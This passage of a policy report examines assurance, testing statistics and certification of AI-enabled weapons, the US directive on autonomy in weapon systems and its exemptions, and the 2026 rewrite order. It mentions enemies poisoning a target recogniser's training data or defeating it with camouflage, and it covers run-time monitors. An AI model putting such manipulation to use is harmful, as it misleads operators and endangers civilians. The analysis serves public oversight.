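# Trust, assurance and certification of AI in weapons, and whether they limit autonomy

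## What trust, assurance and certification mean for a weapon that uses AI

Militaries use artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons to steer drones and missiles, to pick out objects in camera and radar images, and to propose or choose what to attack. Much of this software uses machine learning, in which developers train a program on examples instead of writing out its rules. Governments and manufacturers commonly promise to field such weapons only once the software is, in their usual words, "trusted", "assured" or "certified". The US Department of War made a similar promise about Agent Network, a set of AI programs that scan US intelligence and operational data and present commanders with options. When it launched Agent Network in June 2026, the department committed to "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", according to Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) in *Testing and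 Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*.

Trust, assurance and certification describe how well a system works and how people know this. How much a weapon may do without a person is a separate question. A statement about trust, assurance or certification can easily be mistaken for an answer to that question, so the terms need to be used carefully.

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area and then dives on a target with an explosive charge. Suppose an army wants one that finds armoured vehicles by itself. A camera feeds images to a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. The manufacturer has trained the network on labelled pictures until it distinguishes armoured vehicles from tractors, lorries and everything else with few mistakes. This network is the munition's target recogniser and its only learned component, and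 engineers wrote the rest of the software by hand.

### The terms

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that would justify relying on it for a stated task in stated conditions. Calling a weapon "trusted" therefore describes its users' attitude, which may be mistaken. An operator who has seen a munition dive correctly ten times in clear weather may trust it completely in fog, where it has never been tested. Another may refuse to use it after one odd result, even though it performs better than he does. Over-reliance can kill, as it did with the Patriot missile in 2003. The US Department of Defense, in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), treats both over-reliance and under-reliance as well-studied problems and calls for "calibrated" trust, meaning trust that matches the system's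 trustworthiness.

Assurance is evidence and argument that give justified confidence that a system has the properties claimed for it. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) stresses in *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021) that assurance is not a guarantee. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) further limits that confidence to a system "while operating within its defined scope". Engineers often call this scope the operating conditions. For a weapon, they include the places, weather, targets and enemy actions for which someone has shown that it works. Assurance that a munition works over open farmland in summer therefore does not cover its use over a town under snow.

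Assurance usually takes the form of an assurance case, which Richard and colleagues divide into a claim, the evidence for it and the argument that links them. For the munition, the claim might be that version 4 of the recogniser, in daylight over farmland, mistakes a civilian vehicle for an armoured one less than once in a thousand encounters. Test flights would supply evidence, and the argument would have to include reasons why the test conditions resemble the farmland where the army expects to fight. Richard and colleagues write about AI agents for command staffs. They worry most about cases where the claim and evidence both look sound but nobody has examined the argument linking them, and this worry applies to target recognisers with little change. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns AI with a physical body, also requires an assurance case to name the exact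 software version and operating conditions, and to list the changes after which someone must validate the system again. Dstl also wants the assurance case to include evidence against the claim, reasoning that a team that has found none has probably not looked hard enough.

Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks whether the specification fits the real task. The munition could pass verification and still fail validation. For example, if the specification requires 95% recognition of tanks in a library of photographs, a recogniser may achieve that and still be useless to an army whose real difficulty is telling a tank from the ambulance parked beside it. Test and evaluation is the military's term for trying out a system, before and after fielding, and judging it by the results.

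Certification is a formal decision by an authority that a system meets a stated standard. A weapon may need several certifications. The Department of Defense guidebook lists safety, cybersecurity, interoperability with other forces' equipment, airworthiness and, for autonomous weapons, approval under the US directive on autonomy. An airworthiness certificate for the munition would cover safe flight, but not how the recogniser tells a tank from a tractor, unless the authority had made that part of the standard. Certification also does not settle whether the army fields the weapon. Richard and colleagues separate that decision from testing and evaluation because the official who makes it also weighs operational need, cost and schedule.

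### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy and AI are distinct. In the Department of Defense's usage, autonomy means that people have delegated a task to a machine, and AI is one way for the machine to do it. A munition that homes on any radar signal of a certain type chooses its own target without any learned component, while a drone that uses a neural network as its autopilot may leave every choice of target to its operator.

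The first thing to establish about a weapon is which function runs without a person. The example munition has to fly, find objects, choose one as a target and attack it by diving. Few people worry about automatic flight. The International Committee of the Red Cross, writing in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, calls selecting and attacking targets the "critical functions" and regards human control as a necessary limit on weapons that perform them autonomously. Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, is concerned that the surroundings trigger the weapon and that its user neither knows nor chooses the specific target.

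US policy draws the line in a similar place. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further operator intervention once activated, and it still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous one engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. The same munition could belong to either class, depending on what may be a single software setting. It is semi-autonomous if the recogniser's output goes to a screen and the weapon waits for a command, and autonomous if the output goes straight to the dive routine.

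Classing a weapon as autonomous still gives only a coarse measure of its autonomy. A munition that searches a desert road for ten minutes, for tanks only, supervised by an operator with a working radio link, counts as autonomous. So does one that searches a whole district for six hours, for any vehicle, with no link. The second has much more autonomy, because the degree depends on the kinds of target, the time, the area and whether a person can step in. SIPRI's *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, written with the Red Cross, similarly sorts possible controls into limits on the weapon's parameters (such as target types), limits on the environment of use, and human supervision. These controls can partly substitute for one another. An army that expects the enemy to jam its radio might accept weaker supervision, with or without shrinking the search area to compensate.

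### Why a learned recogniser resists assurance

For conventional software, engineers break a broad requirement into precise ones and trace each to a piece of code. They can't do this for the recogniser, because nobody can specify in pixels what a tank looks like from every angle, which is why it uses machine learning. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) explains that the logic of such a system comes from patterns in its training data. Dstl observes that much of the requirement therefore exists only in that data, in imprecise form. This undermines verification, which needs a complete specification to check against. It also makes errors harder to fix. If the recogniser mistakes a tractor for a tank, engineers can't find and correct a faulty line of code. The manufacturer can retrain the network, but this may change how it behaves on other images.

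Learned components can also fail outside the conditions of their training. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that had learned to recognise a single missile seen at an oblique angle. It failed badly when asked to find several missiles from almost straight above, HotHardware reported in *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*. The program was right about 25% of the time while its confidence score was 90%, according to a 2026 article in Air Force Times. Simpson blamed the training data. The gap between accuracy and confidence matters more than the low accuracy, because an operator who relied on the score would have had no warning of the failure.

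Testers of physical equipment know roughly where to look for trouble. An aircraft behaves smoothly over most of its range of speeds, and physics predicts the exception near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that for most learned components, no theory predicts where behaviour will stop being smooth, and that this may happen at scattered points throughout the range instead of at its edges. Standard experimental designs test a grid of points and assume smooth behaviour in between, so they tend to make such a system look more predictable than it is. The guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, and deliberately searching for failures when measuring the worst case. The operational testers' manual adds test data that the developers never see, including examples unlike anything in the training set. Both measures help, but neither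 can show that testers have found every point where the system performs badly.

An enemy makes all this worse because, unlike fog, it will study the munition and adapt. It can use nets, paint, decoys or a tarpaulin that makes a tank look something like a lorry, and perhaps images slipped into the training data. Dstl's classification of the inputs a program may meet in service separates those caused by a broken sensor from those caused by deliberate attack. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told reporters in an interview carried by Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. He thought it effective in massive offensives, where vehicles stand in the open. A test result for his drones would therefore depend heavily on how the Russian army was operating at the time.

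### How much testing proves

Suppose the recogniser has a fixed probability *p* of making a dangerous mistake each time it encounters a civilian vehicle, and testers stage *n* independent encounters. The chance of no mistakes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If testers see no mistakes, they can calculate the largest *p* that would still give a clean record a reasonable chance, conventionally set at 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which for large *n* is very nearly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, for any *n* above 30, to estimate the risk of complications they have not yet seen.

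If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%. One failure in those 300 trials raises that upper bound to about 1.6%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure, which would take 41 years at twenty flights a day.

Whether a 1% rate is good enough depends on how many civilian vehicles the army's munitions meet. If they meet 10,000 during a war, a 1% rate means about a hundred attacks on them, while a rate of 1 in 100,000 makes even one attack unlikely. It also depends on how the munitions compare with the alternative, which may be artillery or a tired human operator, and tests of the recogniser can't settle that. Dstl describes how much assurance is enough as an unanswered question.

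Aviation engineers faced this arithmetic long before neural networks. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy on test would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years. They concluded that testing alone cannot establish such reliability. A munition does not need to be as reliable as an airliner's flight controls, but testing it presents the same kind of difficulty.

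The manufacturer can test the recogniser more cheaply on stored images, running 300,000 in an afternoon. But the formula applies only to independent trials, and a thousand frames from one video of one lorry are closer to one trial than to a thousand. Image tests also leave out the camera's shaking and the weapon's dive.

A more basic assumption is that trials resemble use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Both calculations are correct, but at the actual ratio of dogs to cats in Germany the accuracy is 90.7%. Wiesbrock proposes modelling how often each situation occurs in service and drawing the tests in that proportion. This seems feasible for trains,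 his worked example, because next year's railway will look much like this year's.

These proportions are not stable in war. The army does not know in advance where it will fight, and the mix of vehicles on a road changes when civilians flee or the enemy starts moving troops in lorries. The enemy also has a reason to find the recogniser's weak points and exploit them repeatedly. *p* then depends partly on what the enemy has learned, so it is no longer a fixed property of the munition. Failures are also no longer independent, because every copy carries the same network and a paint pattern that defeats one copy will defeat the others.

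The manufacturer can respond by retraining the recogniser on fresh images from the front, but the clean record covers only the old version. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that trials support a reliability claim only for the software that went through them, and that carrying results over from earlier versions is probably infeasible with learned components. It also says that testers who already have good grounds for confidence can combine them with new trials by Bayesian inference, a method for updating a prior probability on evidence, and may then need far fewer trials. Such grounds are hard to find, however, for a network whose workings nobody can read.

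A more promising course is for the army to ask for assurance only under narrower conditions, such as over open ground, against vehicles of a distinctive shape, or for the twenty minutes after a reconnaissance flight. Each restriction makes the trials more like actual use. Some restrictions are also easy to enforce automatically, for instance with run-time assurance, in which a simple, checked monitor overrides the unchecked software at a stated limit. A monitor can keep the munition inside a box on the map because position is easy to specify, but to check that the object below is a tank, it would have to be a recogniser itself.

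### What counts as a limit

Narrower claims reduce autonomy only if someone holds the army to them. A rule limits autonomy if it forbids some design or use that would otherwise enter service. For example, a rule that confines the munition to armoured vehicles, an area of five square kilometres and twenty minutes is a limit if some army wanted to use it against other targets, over a larger area or for longer. A duty to write an assurance case does not in itself limit autonomy, since a manufacturer can write a case for a weapon with any degree of autonomy. The duty may even increase autonomy, because good evidence that the recogniser works gives officials a reason to remove the operator.

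Some cases fall in between. If an authority demanded 300,000 representative trials before the munition could dive without a command, the rule would not mention a ban, but it would be a temporary limit because it would keep that design out of service until testing became much cheaper. Prohibiting something no army intends to build would not be a limit in this sense. Existing humanitarian law may already forbid some uses, but SIPRI found in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021) that how far it does so is disputed or underexplored in certain key respects.

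The test is also hard to apply, because it depends on what would have happened without the rule. Refused applications and forced redesigns are the best evidence, but armies seldom publish either. Engineers may drop an idea because they expect a refusal, which leaves no record. A lack of known refusals is therefore weak evidence that a rule does little.

It is usually possible to establish how a rule is built. The details that matter are what someone must claim about the weapon and for which conditions, what evidence they need, who decides whether that evidence suffices, who can waive the requirement, and what happens after a failure. For example, a rule might require the recogniser to mistake fewer than one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a target. If the manager responsible for delivering the weapon to the army on time judges the evidence, a senior official can waive the rule in an emergency,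 and a failed trial leads only to another trial, the autonomous version will probably enter service. If an independent authority judges the evidence, and failure means that the recogniser's output goes to an operator's screen instead of the dive routine, the same threshold moves the decision to attack from the machine to the operator.

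## The US directive on autonomy in weapon systems

The United States has put most of these details into Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, an internal order of the Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the first version in November 2012. According to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, no other country had published such a detailed policy by then. Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved the latest public version in January 2023.

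Pentagon rules require officials to reissue, update or cancel a directive within ten years, and this deadline prompted the 2023 version. Michael Horowitz, whose office oversaw the revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). The directive sets design and testing requirements for all the weapons it covers, and some of the autonomous ones also need approval from senior officials.

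### What the directive covers

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use, including those that apply non-lethal force. It excludes cyber capabilities, which Horowitz told DefenseScoop (2023) have their own policies. It also excludes mines, unexploded ordnance, unarmed vehicles, and unguided or manually guided munitions. The revision added non-weapon autonomous systems to the exclusions, which probably leaves out software that only proposes targets to a person. The directive does not apply to other parts of the government. Human Rights Watch points to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones.

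The 2023 revision changed the definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons little, but it defined a phrase that the 2012 glossary had not. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. Under the 2012 directive, an officer could have argued that "enemy tanks" were such a group, and that a munition that searched for tanks anywhere was therefore semi-autonomous. The 2023 glossary defines the phrase to include a particular formation of tanks but not a particular model of tank.

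### Requirements for every weapon

The directive requires every weapon it covers, including semi-autonomous ones, to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, and the phrase "human in the loop", which usually means such approval, does not appear in it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the judgment can instead concern how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The controls must also show trained operators what the weapon is doing, which actions are theirs, and how to switch its functions off.

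Every weapon must go through verification, validation, and test and evaluation. These should show that it works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. It must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must break off or get new instructions. The directive requires "sufficient confidence" but gives no failure rate or number of trials, so a programme could claim this after 300 clean trials as readily as after 300,000. Minimum thresholds for risk and reliability appear only as a priority for future research, which suggests that in 2023 the Pentagon thought it had yet to work them out.

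The 2012 version said that testing would "ensure" these results, and Human Rights Watch considers "sufficient confidence" weaker. It is, but it is also more accurate, since no feasible amount of testing could ensure that a learned component never fails. But nobody has to say in advance how much confidence is sufficient. A new passage in the glossary explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, not avoiding all risk by never attacking.

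For weapons that use AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the software on new data to correct unwanted behaviour in the field. Any change after the first operational tests then needs its own testing. These requirements are sensible for a munition whose recogniser may need retraining every few weeks, but the faster the army retrains it, the less time testers have to gather evidence about each version.

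### The senior review

An autonomous weapon that does not qualify for an exemption needs the approval of three top officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer, must approve it both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

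Before development, reviewers verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps the weapon to its intended time and area, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and minimises failures. They also check for adequate test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, that operators have suitable training, that someone will monitor changes in its use and surroundings, and that lawyers have finished their review.

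These officials rank well above the manager who has to deliver the weapon on time, but two of the under secretaries run the offices that develop and buy weapons. The director of operational test and evaluation, the Pentagon's chief tester, has a representative on the working group that advises the officials, but no vote.

The review also comes fairly late. It does not apply to laboratory work, early prototypes or field experiments, and in 2023 even the most advanced autonomous weapon programmes were still at that stage, Breaking Defense noted. A service can therefore build and fly a highly autonomous prototype before any of the three officials has to approve it. Using the prototype operationally would count as fielding and require approval.

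Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- autonomous weapons that, under an operator's supervision, defend bases with people in them, or crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft, against sudden or massed attacks, and that engage objects rather than people
- autonomous weapons that, also under supervision, defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels by engaging objects
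- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, for example some kinds of jamming

No single official decides whether a weapon falls into one of these groups. The service developing the weapon submits it for review if the service believes review is required, and can ask the working group for advice. The directive also requires the acquisition office to make services document any claim that a weapon is exempt.

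The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", a phrase the directive does not define. Any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman can request a waiver. A waiver removes both approvals and the checks the officials would have made. It does not remove the human-judgment requirement or the testing requirements, which are in other parts of the directive.

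The main changes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) point in both directions:

| Provision | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an attack | The time the commander and operator intend | The time, area and other conditions they intend |
| Exempt defensive weapons | On-board defence of crewed platforms and static defence of crewed bases | Also networked defence from elsewhere, and defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
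| Loss of the radio link | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not start choosing targets | No separate rule, but any autonomous mode triggers the review unless an exemption applies |
| Changed weapons | General duty to retest | Also a new senior review if the change goes beyond what officials approved |
| Request for a waiver | Three officials together | Any one of four officials |
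| Legal review under a waiver | Still compulsory | No such exception in the waiver paragraph |

The last change may matter less than it seems, and probably matters less than the wider exemptions, because a different paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, still requires the services to conduct legal reviews.

### Three weapons

To find out whether a weapon needs the senior review, an official has to answer five questions in order:

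1. Does the directive cover the weapon?
2. Can it select and engage targets without further intervention in any of its modes?
3. If so, is its intended use exempt?
4. If not, does an earlier approval cover this version?
5. If not, has the deputy secretary granted a waiver?

The US Navy's Phalanx, a ship's gun, can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, which makes it autonomous under the directive even though the crew can stop it. It is exempt because its targets are objects and it protects a ship with people aboard from an attack that may leave only seconds to respond. The exemption depends on how the navy intends to use the gun, and would not cover setting it to fire by itself at boats during a raid on a harbour.

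The exemption becomes broader if the navy mounts the same gun on an uncrewed vessel. The rule for defending uncrewed vehicles, added in 2023, is not limited to sudden or massed attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as "defending" it. He gave the example of a robot dog that carries supplies and has an automatic cannon to protect itself. If it came across a tank formation, it could fight as long as it did not target humans. The directive does not explain whether tanks with people inside would still count as objects.

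Since 2023, the person supervising a networked defence has not had to be at the same site as the weapon. Breaking Defense concluded that such a weapon may still fire if the network fails and nobody on site is watching. This is debatable, because the directive defines a supervised weapon as one designed to let operators stop it before it does unacceptable damage, which an operator with no connection can't do. But the definition concerns the weapon's design, and the navy could argue that a temporary network failure doesn't change what the weapon was designed to do.

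The second weapon is a munition that an operator sends at a tank he has marked on a screen. Because he selected the target, the munition is semi-autonomous and exempt, even if a neural network does all the tracking and steering. The same is true if he marks a column of tanks, which is a specific target group.

A munition's semi-autonomous status is harder to verify when it locks on only after launch. Suppose an operator learns of a tank behind a ridge and sends a munition there, where its seeker switches on. The directive still classes the munition as semi-autonomous if tactics and procedures "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the targets the operator selected. But if another vehicle has taken the tank's place, the munition may attack something that nobody chose. Its classification therefore depends partly on how recent the operator's information is, which inspecting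 the hardware would not reveal.

The munition loses its exemption if the manufacturer adds a mode in which it attacks without a marked target, even if the army expects to use the other mode most of the time. This also applies if a later software update adds such a mode. Commanders may not add one in the field without approval.

The third weapon circles over a district for an hour and attacks any armoured vehicle that its recogniser finds. Armoured vehicles are a general class of target, so nobody has selected a target group. Because the munition also attacks with explosives, none of the exemptions fits. The army could perhaps use Kallenborn's argument to present the munition as a supervised defence of other drones. Otherwise it needs both approvals or a waiver. The same would be true if the munition hunted soldiers, because the directive does not separately prohibit autonomous weapons that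 target people.

The directive requires a munition to keep to the time and area that the commander and operator intend, but this does not limit the length of time or the size of the area they choose. A munition that searches three districts for six hours meets the requirement if that is what they intend.

The army would need a new review if changes to the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures took the munition outside what the officials had approved. How often this happened would depend on how broadly they worded the first approval. If they approved attacks on armoured vehicles in open country, the army would need another review to use the munition in towns, but if they approved attacks on military vehicles in general, it could change a great deal without one.

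### How much human judgment is "appropriate"

Human Rights Watch objects that neither version of the directive explains what level of human judgment is "appropriate", or who will decide. The US government addressed the first point in a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calling "appropriate" a flexible term and arguing that no fixed level of judgment suits every situation. It said the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon.

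The example of the ship's gun supports the government's position, because the gun would often fire too late if a sailor had to approve every shot. The crew can use their judgment beforehand to decide whether the threat justifies automatic fire, and can keep watching afterwards. Human Rights Watch itself accepts that an exemption for this kind of defence may be legitimate. The word makes little difference for the munition sent at a marked tank, because the operator has already judged the individual target.

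The disagreement matters for the third weapon. One official might find that a commander exercised appropriate judgment by studying the district and choosing the hour and the type of target. Another might insist that nobody can judge an attack without knowing which vehicle the munition will hit and what is parked next to it. Both readings fit the directive, which gives the officials no way to settle their disagreement. The white paper gives good reasons against setting one level for all weapons, but they don't apply to a minimum for each class. The Pentagon could, for instance, set a maximum search time for munitions without a radio link without setting one for the ship's gun.

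Who determines the level is clearer than Human Rights Watch suggests, at least for the third weapon, where the three reviewing officials must verify it. For the other two, the service that develops the weapon mostly determines the level. The clause thus gives discretion to particular people, and how far it limits autonomy will depend on what they think and who appoints them.

### What the review has done so far

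The only clear public statement about the review's use dates from 2019, when the directive was more than six years old. Pentagon spokesperson Elissa Smith said in Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019), "To date, no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review".

Later answers have been less informative. In January 2023 an official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual weapons, according to Human Rights Watch. Horowitz gave much the same reply that summer, though he told DefenseScoop (2023) that "lots of conversations" were going on about different systems. In November the Pentagon was planning to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles under its Replicator programme. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that a spokeswoman would not say whether any fully autonomous lethal weapon was under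 formal assessment. The Pentagon does not appear to have given any later count. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed or was developing such weapons.

The 2019 statement could mean that the review had no effect because no service wanted a weapon that required it. Breaking Defense favoured this explanation at the time, reporting that officers consistently wanted AI to help people, not replace them. The statement could also mean that the review had a large effect, because services kept an operator in their designs to avoid asking three senior officials for permission. Breaking Defense later raised a third possibility, that weapons which would have needed the review had received waivers. The public record does not show which explanation is right, and no refusals are known.

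Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, compared the review to a stop sign, because a programme has to halt and look before it may go. He said that under the 2012 version it was unclear whom to ask or how to start. The revision added a flowchart and the working group, which made the procedure much easier to follow. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the revision was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light". If confusion had been deterring people from proposing autonomous weapons, the clearer procedure may have removed an unintended limit.

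Mistaken beliefs about the directive could have had a similar effect. War on the Rocks and *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, both point out that the US has no requirement for a human in the loop, though officials and experts often cite one. In 2019 Smith asked a reporter not to describe the policy in those terms. But in June 2026 a department official cited the directive for the claim that "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. An engineer who believed this might never propose the third munition, even though the directive would allow him to.

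### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required a review every year after that. The update must fit the memorandum's general policy, which includes removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also rigorous testing and AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

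The memorandum does not mention the senior review, the waiver or human judgment over the use of force, so the Pentagon could comply by changing a great deal or very little. The closest it comes to requiring human control of a weapon is the term "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action as needed. The third munition could meet that definition if an operator had a working link and could call it off, even if no one had chosen any of its targets.

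Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later. Gallego (2026) feared that a hurried update would weaken safeguards and lead to the deaths of American troops and civilians. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and how the Pentagon would stop enemies from manipulating weapons into causing it. He also asked about civilians in countries that host US forces, whether allies had been briefed, whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff working on civilian harm, and whether adversaries might exploit such incidents to deprive the United States of its foreign bases. He requested answers by 26 June, and had received no reply when NOTUS spoke to him that month. His six questions did not cover how many weapons had gone through the senior review or avoided it by a waiver, which would have helped to show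 what the update might remove.

Horowitz, who had by then left the Pentagon, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first. This is plausible, since commanders have little use for a weapon that might hit their own troops. But the military could put reliability first and still field a very reliable munition that chooses its own targets for six hours.

As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, no revised directive appears to be public, so the 2023 version is still the latest one that outsiders can examine. The Pentagon may have finished a new version without releasing it.

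Analysts have mostly argued about definitions. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours updating the existing ones. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the term "autonomous weapon system" include software that selects targets and directs other weapons, which would bring more systems under the directive. The 2023 revision suggests that the exemptions deserve at least as much attention, because a few words added to them took whole groups of weapons out of the review while the human-judgment clause stayed the same.

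The Pentagon is creating an organisation that may want many such weapons. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and an internal memo of 30 November set October 2027 as the target for it to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its mission is to build large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems quickly. Many of these may leave the choice of target to an operator. But if the review had little effect before 2019 because nobody wanted the weapons it covers, that lack of demand is becoming less likely to last.

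### What Congress requires

The directive is policy, not law, so the Pentagon's leaders can rewrite it without asking Congress. Congress has so far mainly required them to report what they do, and the Congressional Research Service lists three such provisions in the annual defence acts. The act for 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive, and explain it, within 30 days, so the committees should learn of a new version even if the public does not. The act for 2025 requires yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

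None of these reporting duties stops a weapon, but a deputy secretary who has to tell Congress about a waiver may be more reluctant to grant one, and the committees can respond by asking questions or withholding money. The yearly reports should also contain the figures that the Pentagon has withheld from journalists.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill, completed on 10 June 2026, would go further. It would write the senior review into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The secretary could then no longer abolish the review by reissuing the directive. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee was not trying to stop autonomous weapons in general, and urged the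 Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill had not yet reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June.

The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and NOTUS noted that it does not specify what that judgment would look like. But it does require that operators be able to supervise the weapons, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe, and that the weapons keep records of how they selected targets. The ship's gun could probably meet these conditions with few changes. The third munition could meet them only while its radio link worked. If the provision became law and officials read it strictly, it would rule out a version that searches for targets for an hour with no link. The 2023 directive lets three officials approve such a version.

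The draft makes the director of operational test and evaluation responsible for checking that weapons work against an adapting enemy. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut funding for the director's office by two-thirds.

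## The Pentagon's responsible-AI and testing rules

Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons, so it probably leaves out programs that propose targets to an officer but do not fire. The Pentagon also has rules for all of its AI, including those programs. Some of these rules are ethical commitments, which the department calls Responsible AI, and the rest govern testing. None of them limits how much a weapon may do without a person, so they can affect autonomy only indirectly, through what testers demand before a system enters service.

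### Five principles and six tenets

Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted five ethical principles for AI in a February 2020 memo. Staff must use appropriate judgment and stay responsible for the AI they build and use (the "responsible" principle), and try to minimise unintended bias ("equitable"). They must understand the technology and be able to audit its data and design ("traceable"). Each system must have well-defined uses and be tested within them ("reliable"), and people must be able to notice unintended behaviour and switch the system off ("governable").

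A munition that attacks any armoured vehicle it finds in a district could meet all five, though without a radio link it might not meet the last.

Deputy Secretary Hicks reaffirmed the principles in May 2021 and added six tenets for putting them into practice:

- governance, meaning clear oversight and accountability in each part of the department
- warfighter trust, through training and a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence, and feedback from users
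- a product and acquisition life cycle in which staff manage the risks of AI throughout
- requirements validation, so that Responsible AI forms part of what the military formally asks of a system
- an "ecosystem" of cooperation with universities, companies and allies
- a trained workforce

Most of this concerns how the department organises itself. The tenets on trust and requirements apply most directly to individual weapons, though the trust tenet, despite its name, is mainly about evidence of trustworthiness.

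The Pentagon meant Responsible AI to speed up adoption of AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Pentagon's 2022 implementation plan treats trust as a way to overcome users' uncertainty and hesitancy. A policy with that purpose is unlikely to limit autonomy, though it could keep out weapons that work badly.

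The plan split the tenets into 64 tasks. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) writes the guidance, while the armed services and defence agencies do much of the work and find their own staff for it. In April 2026, CDAO records still listed 29 of the 64 tasks as unfinished, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, said in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the tenets are "a memo" and not a department instruction, though the department has signalled that people should implement them. The tenets are weak mainly because no official appears to have a duty to stop a project that ignores them. Their form is only part of the explanation, since a defence secretary can also give orders by memo, with named officials and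 deadlines.

### What auditors found in ten projects

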